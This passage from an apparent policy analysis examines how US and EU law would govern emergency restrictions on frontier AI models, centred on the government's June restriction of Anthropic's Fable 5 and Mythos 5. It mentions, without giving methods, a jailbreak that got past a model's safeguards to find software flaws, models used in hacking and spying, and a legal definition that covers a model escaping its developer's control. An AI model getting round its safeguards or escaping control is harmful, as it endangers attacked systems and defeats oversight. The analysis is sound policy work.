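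The refusal is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. One ground for withholding the framework is an exemption for information properly classified to protect national security. Either officials classified at least part of the document, or the August comment was careless. Showing the framework to companies doesn't prove it was unclassified, because some of their staff have security clearances. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

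The administration has since relied on another voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 30 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its main elements as independent audits and stronger internal controls, including controls to stop models from hacking other systems. Such controls might have caught OpenAI's agents earlier. The president called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. As Duball describes it, the commitment also doesn't specify how much evidence would justify an order.

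### The arguments over secrecy

There is a strong case for keeping the test tasks themselves secret. Campus Technology points out that a detailed public benchmark of offensive hacking would help malicious actors evaluate and improve their own systems. The tasks might reveal which weaknesses worry the NSA most, or how it breaks into networks abroad. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless, or keep a model's score just below a published threshold to avoid review.

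The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether officials treat developers consistently. Suppose the NSA director designates one company's model but not a rival's that did equally well on public tests. The secret tests may have revealed a real difference, or the director may have favoured the rival. Outsiders couldn't tell which, and the designated company would struggle to object without knowing the standard. This is a practical concern because a senator questioned the administration's motives towards Anthropic over the summer.

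Five Democratic senators, including Warner, raised the issue in a letter of 3 August. They asked which agencies decide, whether independent experts take part, and how a developer can appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, made a similar request in a letter to the president from 28 organisations. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, noted that the signatories included Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left. The signatories accept that there may be good reasons to withhold some portions, but argue that the standards, structure and operation of the review should be public. They add that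 a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories.

The case for secrecy is weaker for information further removed from the test itself. Publishing the test's tasks would help attackers directly. Publishing a general description of the threshold, such as "can take over a defended network without human help", would give them almost nothing, since the companies have published comparable descriptions. A review deadline or an appeals procedure would be of no use to them. The names of trusted partners are more sensitive, because an attacker who wanted the model might try to steal a partner's login, but the criteria for choosing partners are not.

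The Federation of American Scientists proposes that outsiders check the tests without publishing them. The Pentagon would appoint assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The assessors would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, because the Pentagon would appoint them and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They could still catch technical errors, which would be better than having no second opinion.

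Outsiders can use public tests to make rough comparisons, but officials may have reduced these too. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carry out the order. CAISI still released findings on Chinese models in July and September, so any pause was incomplete, but those findings can't show whether the government treats American developers alike.

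### The lines that companies have published

The large developers have published policies that describe which abilities they consider dangerous. Each company writes its own and can change it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two cyber levels, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one, Cyber Uplift Level 1. Either company may have changed its wording since.

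| Level | What the model can do | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Puts sufficient safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Requires safeguards during development as well |
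| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Reviews the case that the model is safe before releasing it outside the company |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 set no formal cyber threshold. It listed the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as one that needed investigation and might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has since replaced that version. Its decisions to withhold Mythos Preview and to block penetration testing on Fable 5 give a clearer idea of where it draws the line in practice.

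OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its level by how much harm the model adds, which is closer to capability gain. A model that only matches tools already in wide use might therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

People can apply the same definition and still disagree about whether a model meets it. OpenAI's High level has two criteria, and meeting either is enough. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks by itself, which falls short of the first criterion because that requires reasonably hardened targets. But the model also found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, which seems to meet the second. Mythos Preview would therefore probably count as High, although someone who had read only UK AISI's report might have concluded otherwise. Two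 competent testers could also disagree about whether the same network is "reasonably hardened", because the term has no agreed meaning.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 measures the harm instead of the model's skill. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

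- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight matters greatly for hacking. In the spying campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If a similar group used a model to cause $2 billion of damage, its lawyers and the state's could argue about whether a few minutes of human approval count as meaningful oversight. If they do, the attack would not meet the cyberattack part of the definition, despite the damage.

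The law also excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI model. Anthropic mainly argued in June that other companies' models could find the same flaws. That would not meet this exclusion, but the presence of some of the flaws in public catalogues might. California's baseline therefore does not move every time a developer releases a stronger model.

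"Foreseeable and material" comes closest of these lines to an evidence threshold, though it contains no number. A 5% chance of a $10 billion attack might well be material, but it is unclear from the definition whether a 0.1% chance would be. The definition also requires a single incident, so it might not cover a thousand separate break-ins at small businesses that cost $2 million each, whereas an expected-loss calculation would count the full $2 billion in damage.

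The definition mainly determines what large developers must assess and disclose. They have to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do to reduce them. Finding such a risk does not by itself require the state or the company to take the model off the market.

### What a capability threshold leaves undecided

Passing one of these capability thresholds leads to a review, more safeguards or an invitation to share the model with the government. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. The company had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards. It still released the model.

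OpenAI used a very low evidence threshold there, and it was right to, because safeguards have far smaller downsides than a withdrawal. If a developer cannot rule out that a model will help someone do serious harm, that is a sensible reason for extra monitoring or a government test. It would be far too weak a reason to take the model away from all its users, since almost nobody can rule that out for a frontier model.

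The Fable 5 case shows the difference between a capable model and an emergency. The model's underlying abilities did not change between 9 June, when Anthropic released it, and 12 June, when the government restricted it. If ability alone had justified an order, officials should have acted before the release. Over those three days, the evidence that users could get past the safeguards changed. To know whether that was an emergency, officials needed to estimate how likely attackers were to get dangerous help by bypassing the safeguards, and how much of that help they could have got elsewhere.

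A model that is well below every threshold can also require urgent action. Suppose a criminal group is using a mediocre commercial model to write convincing messages and sort stolen passwords during an attack on a hospital. The model would pass no test of advanced hacking, but the harm is certain because it is already happening. The developer can close the group's accounts within minutes at almost no cost, so C/L is tiny and officials should ask the developer to do so at once. Withdrawing the model from everybody else would prevent little more harm, because the group could switch to another one.

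Officials who learn that a model has passed a capability threshold know that a mistake could do serious harm, which is a good reason to test the model early and agree in advance whom to contact. Neither the executive order nor the published company policies set a standard of evidence for an emergency restriction. The unpublished framework may set one, but the developers who have read it have not said so publicly.

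## The legal powers and the proof each one requires

In June, no US law set a standard of proof for an AI emergency, so the Commerce Department used export law. Export law let it act within hours and on very little stated evidence, but may not cover a model that people use over the internet.

### "Is informed" letters

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad, including software and technical information. Companies usually check a public list to see whether a product needs a licence for a particular country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without a draft rule or public comment, and the government doesn't publish the letter.

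Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often before issuing a broader public rule. Nvidia received one in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). A chip company knows what it is shipping and to whom, but the June letter covered every foreign person in the world and two models that stayed on Anthropic's servers.

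A company can't safely ignore a letter while disputing it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the regulations, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cited two grounds, a regulation on foreign military intelligence and a section of the 2018 act on emerging technology.

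### The military-intelligence ground

Lutnick cited the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. Paragraph (a) applies to exporters who know that an item is meant for military intelligence in a listed country. Under paragraph (b), which Lutnick used, BIS can require a licence because there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence, regardless of what the exporter knows. The listed countries are China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, plus a few under tighter controls, such as Iran and North Korea.

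The regulation sets no probability threshold for "unacceptable". An official could reasonably call a 1% chance unacceptable if the possible harm were large enough, but nobody has to estimate either the chance or the harm. BIS doesn't have to set out its evidence, hear from the company or consult another agency before it sends the letter. The company can then apply for a licence, but BIS reviews the application "with a presumption of denial".

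The regulation defines a military-intelligence "end user" as an intelligence or reconnaissance body of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. Civilian spy agencies fall under a different section. A military-intelligence "end use" means developing, running or maintaining certain military items for such a body, so a break-in at an American bank wouldn't obviously count. But paragraph (b) also covers a risk that the item is for one of these bodies, whatever the body does with it, so it would apply if a GRU hacking unit had a Fable 5 account.

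Freifeld, who saw the letter, reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

### The emerging-technology ground

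The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code. In the January 2024 text reproduced by FindLaw, the section allows the Commerce Secretary to impose interim controls on emerging technology "by informing a person that a license is required", which is what an "is informed" letter does.

The Secretary can do this only for technology that the government has identified through a process set out earlier in the section. The president leads that process, working with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and the technology must be "essential to the national security of the United States". Officials must consider how far other countries have developed it, how controls would affect its development in America, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. They must also let the public comment.

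This test is much more demanding than "unacceptable risk". If officials had applied it to Fable 5, they would have had to consider Anthropic's main argument, because the ability of the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 to do the same tasks bears directly on whether a US control would work. But they can't have held a public comment period on these two models in the three days between the launch and the letter.

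Section 4817 also forbids controls on anything protected by section 1702(b), which exempts publications, films and other "informational materials" from sanctions law. Harvard Law Review describes this exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack, which may be true of the regulations in general but is not true of section 4817. If a model's written answers count as informational materials, Commerce could not have used section 4817 to control them.

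### Deemed exports

The deemed-export rule treats a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa reads a controlled design, the law treats the company as having exported it to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so a colleague with a green card could read the same file without a licence.

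The rule fits Anthropic's engineers fairly well if their work gives them access to the models' weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) says the weights fit export law most clearly because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. He also warns that this control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

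Ordinary users send a question over the internet and get an answer, but they never receive the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that businesses have relied on since. Under these opinions, letting a customer abroad use software on an American server is not an export of that software, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

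In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Critics of the order take the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have that power yet. The bill is weaker evidence than the BIS opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to settle a doubt, and this one had not become law when Lutnick sent the letter.

Commerce could reply that the answers themselves are exports. The regulations' definition of technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that this arguably covers answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack, since the regulations control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. The user receives the answer, so the release requirement is met. But this argument would justify requiring a licence only for dangerous answers, not for every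 conversation about a recipe or a spreadsheet. Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help to build.

Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Commerce could argue that if enough answers add up to a copy, giving access to the model is a slow way of exporting it. Harvard Law Review's essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. With much effort, engineers can work back from object code to the source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. There seems to be little reason to treat distillation differently.

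Anthropic might have argued that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, but that argument seems weak for Fable 5 because people could use the model but not obtain a copy. The same fact also weakens Commerce's case, because it is difficult to argue that Anthropic exported a model to people who never received it. Commerce probably had the weaker argument on this point under its own past rules.

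### Whether the regulation fits a worldwide ban

Section 744.22 lists particular countries, and its paragraph (b) refers to "specific exports", but Lutnick's letter required a licence for users in every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, "without precedent".

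The government's best answer is that the regulation covers diversion. A Russian intelligence officer is more likely to use a front company in a friendly country than to open an account in Moscow under their own name. Anthropic couldn't reliably determine its users' nationalities, so every foreign account carried some risk of diversion. In 2025, Anthropic discovered that a state-sponsored Chinese group had gained access to Claude and used it in a spying campaign.

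That argument supports some kind of control, but it doesn't justify this one. A front company can be American, and an officer can steal an American's password, so barring foreigners wouldn't have prevented either. The risk also applies to every other American model that is good at hacking. The argument would better support making Anthropic check who its customers were.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have published a control in a temporary category of its list (0Y521) once it had identified the technical features that concerned it. That control would have applied to every developer and made clear what was restricted. The Biden administration had put model weights on the list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. Sanctions law, which the Treasury administers, already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but it has no equivalent of an "is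 informed" letter and exempts informational materials.

### The government's chances in court

Even with these weaknesses, Commerce might well have won a lawsuit. Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the regulations, which includes most American technology, so Commerce could use it even though AI models are not on the control list. Congress also expressly provided for letters to individual companies. To support the emerging-technology ground, the government could point out that Commerce included AI in a list of possible emerging technologies when it asked for public comments in 2018. But Commerce was asking for ideas, and it made no finding in that request that any particular model was essential to national security.

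Judges have also tended to side with the government on export controls. Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. The 2018 act makes this easier by exempting Commerce's export functions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts normally ask whether an agency had good reasons. A challenger has to show that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said the second kind of claim is available only in narrow circumstances, such as when an agency does something a statute specifically prohibits. An order based on little evidence could survive that test.

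Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, which HSF Kramer thinks may have been faster. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court to strike down the order. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later, leaving little for the court to block.

### Questions from Congress and Kessler's answers

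Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked twelve questions about the standards and "evidentiary thresholds" behind the order, including:

- What facts showed an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use?
- Which tests did officials rely on, and who carried them out?
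- Could other public models do the same, and had the department tested them all against one standard?
- Did Anthropic receive the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order?
- What would Anthropic have to do to get the restriction lifted?

They also asked whether the department had followed the process for identifying emerging technology. The letter cites the wrong paragraph of section 4817, but the section does require this process.

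Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that "is informed" letters don't require the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. This is a good answer for the military-intelligence ground but an incomplete one for the emerging-technology ground, because the government must identify the technology through an interagency process before Commerce can control it.

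Kessler wouldn't confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. His answer leaves unclear what CAISI had tested by 12 June. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers judged even the original safeguards extremely strong, so if the order relied on CAISI's work, either the department drew a different conclusion from it or CAISI revised its judgment.

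He also told the committee, as S&P Global reported, that developers had learned BIS could restrict their models if they ignored the voluntary framework in the June executive order. This makes the framework look less voluntary. The five senators raised the same problem in their August letter to the administration, published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), when they asked what legal authority officials have for getting a developer to change a model by raising the prospect of an export control.

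### Xiaomi's case against the Pentagon

In 2021 a court examined the Pentagon's reasons for listing Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company". The listing, made that January, barred Americans from investing in Xiaomi. The law required the Pentagon to show that the company was owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military, a government ministry or the defence industry.

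The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G and AI, which have military uses, and on a state award its founder had received for "outstanding builders of socialism with Chinese characteristics". Xiaomi sued in Washington, and on 12 March Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing while the case continued. He found that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that hundreds of other business people had received the same award. Neither fact came close to showing that the military controlled the company. In May, the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

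Contreras applied the "substantial evidence" test, a low standard that an agency can meet without showing that its conclusion is more likely than not. The Pentagon failed because its facts had so little to do with the finding that the law required. A judge applying the same test to the June order would have asked how a jailbreak that finds known software flaws shows that foreign military intelligence is likely to get the model. Amazon's report alone would not have been a good answer, but firm evidence that a Chinese military unit had gained access would have been.

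But Xiaomi sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic could not have used against an export control. In September 2025, another judge of the same court upheld the Pentagon's listing of the drone maker DJI under a later and broader law, although he rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons. Xiaomi also waited eight weeks for its injunction, while the restriction on Fable 5 lasted less than three.

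### Emergency directives to federal agencies

CISA has a much narrower power with a clearer standard. Under a federal information security law, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, can issue an emergency directive in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. CISA therefore doesn't have to wait for a confirmed attack.

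The same law limits how CISA uses this power. CISA must state its reasons for a directive and how long it will last, use the least intrusive means it can, and keep the directive in force for the shortest practicable time. In December 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, CISA gave agencies less than a day to disconnect the affected products. A year later, it gave them six days to deal with the Log4Shell vulnerability on systems exposed to the internet.

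These directives bind only civilian federal agencies, and exclude the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. In June, CISA could have used one to order agencies to patch the flaws described in Amazon's report or to stop using Fable 5. But it could not have ordered Anthropic to do anything, or kept attackers from using the model. The low standard of proof makes sense because a false alarm mostly burdens the government itself.

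### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, including the power to withdraw them, took effect on 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used these powers in June.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". A systemic risk is, roughly, a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For these stronger measures, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", though the Commission would find it hard to justify them on weaker evidence.

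The Commission can begin an evaluation after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, who must have reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk. Amazon's report might have been enough for such an alert, but the Commission would then have had to investigate. It must also give its grounds and allow the developer at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. Although the act calls these measures requests, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can review the fine.

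### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to Rep. Obernolte's office (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an urgent risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The bill requires the same level of harm as California's SB 53, but it also covers help with a "cyber weapon" if that help isn't publicly available. A hacking campaign directed by people could therefore count under the bill, whereas California's definition might exclude it because people are involved.

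The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes two kinds of order. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. This order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

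This combination is sensible because officials could act quickly on incomplete evidence but would need more to keep a restriction in place. However, the summary doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be at the hearing. Commerce might also get around the bill by sending an "is informed" letter that gives foreign military intelligence as the reason, because federal officials would have to use the bill's process only when restricting a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds".

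The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after determining that a serious incident "has occurred". The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. This standard is easier to apply than one based on a forecast, but officials would have to wait for harm or a loss of control before using the power.

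### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and met the same harm thresholds as in California. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency could suspend a model.

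The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators who check models, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Judges might consider that harm anyway, since they usually weigh the harm on both sides before ordering someone to stop doing something, but the developer could argue that it doesn't count because the law lists only the harm of blocking the model.

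After June, it is easy to see why Anthropic wanted a judge involved. A court would have asked for the evidence that the company says it never received, and a hostile official could not have acted alone. But the draft goes further than it needs to. A federal judge can issue a temporary order within a day, though deciding technical questions without relying on the government's experts may take much longer. If criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals, people could die during that delay. The FRONTIER Act reduces the danger of arbitrary orders by making them expire and letting the developer challenge them afterwards.

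Anthropic told lawmakers in October that it would revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough". It also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### Where the bills stood in December

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft had become law by early December 2026. A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act had pushed for a committee to amend and vote on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. AI bills in general moved slowly. By mid-September, none of the eleven that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse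 and have to be reintroduced.

Semafor reported in September that a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it dealt with biological or nuclear threats, so it might not cover hacking. In the autumn Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold.

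### What each standard would have required in June

The table applies each standard to the public evidence available when the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as if every law and bill had been in force.

| Standard | What officials would have needed | Whether the public evidence was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules on military intelligence | A conclusion that the risk of foreign military intelligence getting the models was unacceptable | Impossible to judge, because the rule doesn't define "unacceptable" |
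| Emerging-technology law | An interagency finding, after public comment, that the technology was essential to national security | No: officials have published no such finding |
| CISA emergency directive | A reasonable suspicion of a substantial threat to federal agencies' systems | Possibly, but only for orders to those agencies |
| EU AI Act | An evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern, to require safeguards; a necessary and appropriate request, to require withdrawal | Enough to start an evaluation, but not to order a withdrawal |
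| FRONTIER Act | A preliminary determination of an imminent catastrophic risk, with a chance for Anthropic to fix the problem if time allowed | Probably not, unless the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident that had already happened | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk that persuaded a judge | No |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have used its comparison with weaker models to argue that the help was already "publicly available". But the bill's separate exclusion for public information counts only sources other than general-purpose AI models, and Commerce could have replied that help from another company's model shouldn't count here either. The two sides would have had the same argument as in June, but at a hearing where the Secretary had the burden of proof.

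Secret evidence could change several of these answers. Proof that a foreign military unit was using Fable 5 to prepare an attack on a power grid might have met even the standard in Anthropic's draft.

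## What officials tell the developer

Proof that a foreign military unit was using Fable 5 would also have helped Anthropic, which could then have closed the unit's accounts. However, the letter the company received on 12 June did not explain the threat. Officials can have good reasons to tell a developer very little, but most of those reasons justify withholding only part of what they know, and only for a limited time.

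### What a developer can do with the information

A developer has the model, the logs and the people who built the safeguards, so it can usually check a claimed flaw faster than anyone else. If the flaw is real, only the developer of a closed model can fix it for every user.

Telling the developer about a concern can also correct officials' mistakes. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain in March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic can't do that, because it has no access to a version of Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials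 had raised it beforehand. The government later stopped defending the claim.

A developer needs only some of what officials know, and it seldom needs to know their source. It needs the prompts, the answers and the model version to reproduce a jailbreak, and dates or suspicious accounts to search its logs. To contest a restriction, it needs to know what harm officials expect and what would persuade them to lift it.

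### Reasons for silence

| Reason | What officials can justify withholding | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting an intelligence source or method | Where the information came from, and details that only that source could know | Sometimes decades |
| Protecting an informant | The name of the customer, partner or rival that reported the problem | As long as the developer could retaliate |
| Keeping an attack method from spreading | The technique, from everyone who doesn't need it to fix the flaw | Until the fix works |
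| Denying the developer time to resist | The timing and form of the order | Until the order takes effect |

The best reason for officials to withhold information from a developer is to protect an intelligence source, which even a small detail can reveal. If an agency gives a developer three account names and the developer closes exactly those accounts an hour later, the attackers may realise they are being monitored. To avoid this, officials may prefer to leave the accounts open for a few days. But the attackers can keep using the model during that time, so somebody should decide explicitly whether protecting the source is worth that risk.

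An informant may need protection too. A small company that builds its product on a developer's model could lose access to the model after reporting a flaw. Officials can withhold the company's name but still say whether it is a customer or a competitor, which helps the developer judge the report. They had no such reason to withhold Amazon's name in June, because Amazon had gone to Anthropic first. Its role soon became public anyway, for instance in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

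The risk that an attack method will spread is a reason not to publish it, but a poor reason to withhold it from the developer, because officials can send the prompts to a few named engineers over a secure channel. If the method works on several companies' models, officials should tell all of those companies at the same time, since one company's fix might show attackers what to try on the others.

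The benefit of a surprise order depends on what the developer could do with a warning. A company that runs a model on its own servers can't hide it from the government. It could lobby or go to court, but those are legitimate responses. But a company planning to publish a model's weights could put them online within minutes, and no later order could undo that. Surprise makes sense in that case, or if officials suspect somebody inside the company. In June, officials spent hours arguing with Anthropic by telephone before they sent the letter, so they can't have been very worried about giving it time to resist.

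### Notice and unclassified evidence in US courts

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many national security cases, set out the main rule in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The State Department had designated the council as part of a foreign terrorist organisation without warning it. The court held that officials must first tell an organisation what they intend to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing. They could withhold classified evidence. They could postpone the notice if they showed a particular need, but a general appeal to national security was not enough. The court left the designation in force while the department corrected its procedure.

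*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) extended the rule to a business deal. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The court ruled that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before losing its property.

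The same court restated the rule on 18 August 2026 in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Judge Garcia, 2026). The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company". It argued that a warning would give such companies time to hide their ties to the Chinese government, for example by moving assets into new firms. The court accepted that a risk of evasion can justify delaying a warning, and cited an earlier case in which officials seized a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away. But the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai would evade anything, and Hesai already knew of officials' interest because they had listed it once before.

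The Pentagon also argued that the lack of notice made no difference, since Hesai hadn't identified any evidence that would have changed the decision. The court refused to assume this. A company can hardly show how it would have answered evidence it had no chance to see in time.

Officials can sometimes give notice and still act quickly by making an order take effect in stages. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to find any software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, within 30 days and to begin removing it after 90. Kaspersky sent a written reply in November, and the department confirmed its decision in December, just before the removals were due to start. The announcement had already damaged the company's reputation, and officials may not have read the reply with open minds. Congress then banned the software. No court decided whether the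 chance to reply had been adequate, because Kaspersky's lawsuits failed on other grounds.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the government gave the courts secret evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and said it had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion because he thought secret evidence raised obvious constitutional concerns. The court did not forbid such evidence, but the result suggests that officials with a good public case can often leave it out.

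These rulings suggest that Anthropic might have had a stronger constitutional complaint about the lack of notice in June than about Commerce's use of export law. Commerce would have replied that the danger was urgent and that nobody has a right to export. Even a win might have helped Anthropic very little. Hesai sued in May 2024 and waited more than two years for its ruling. The Iranian council won the right to reply but stayed on the list.

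### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

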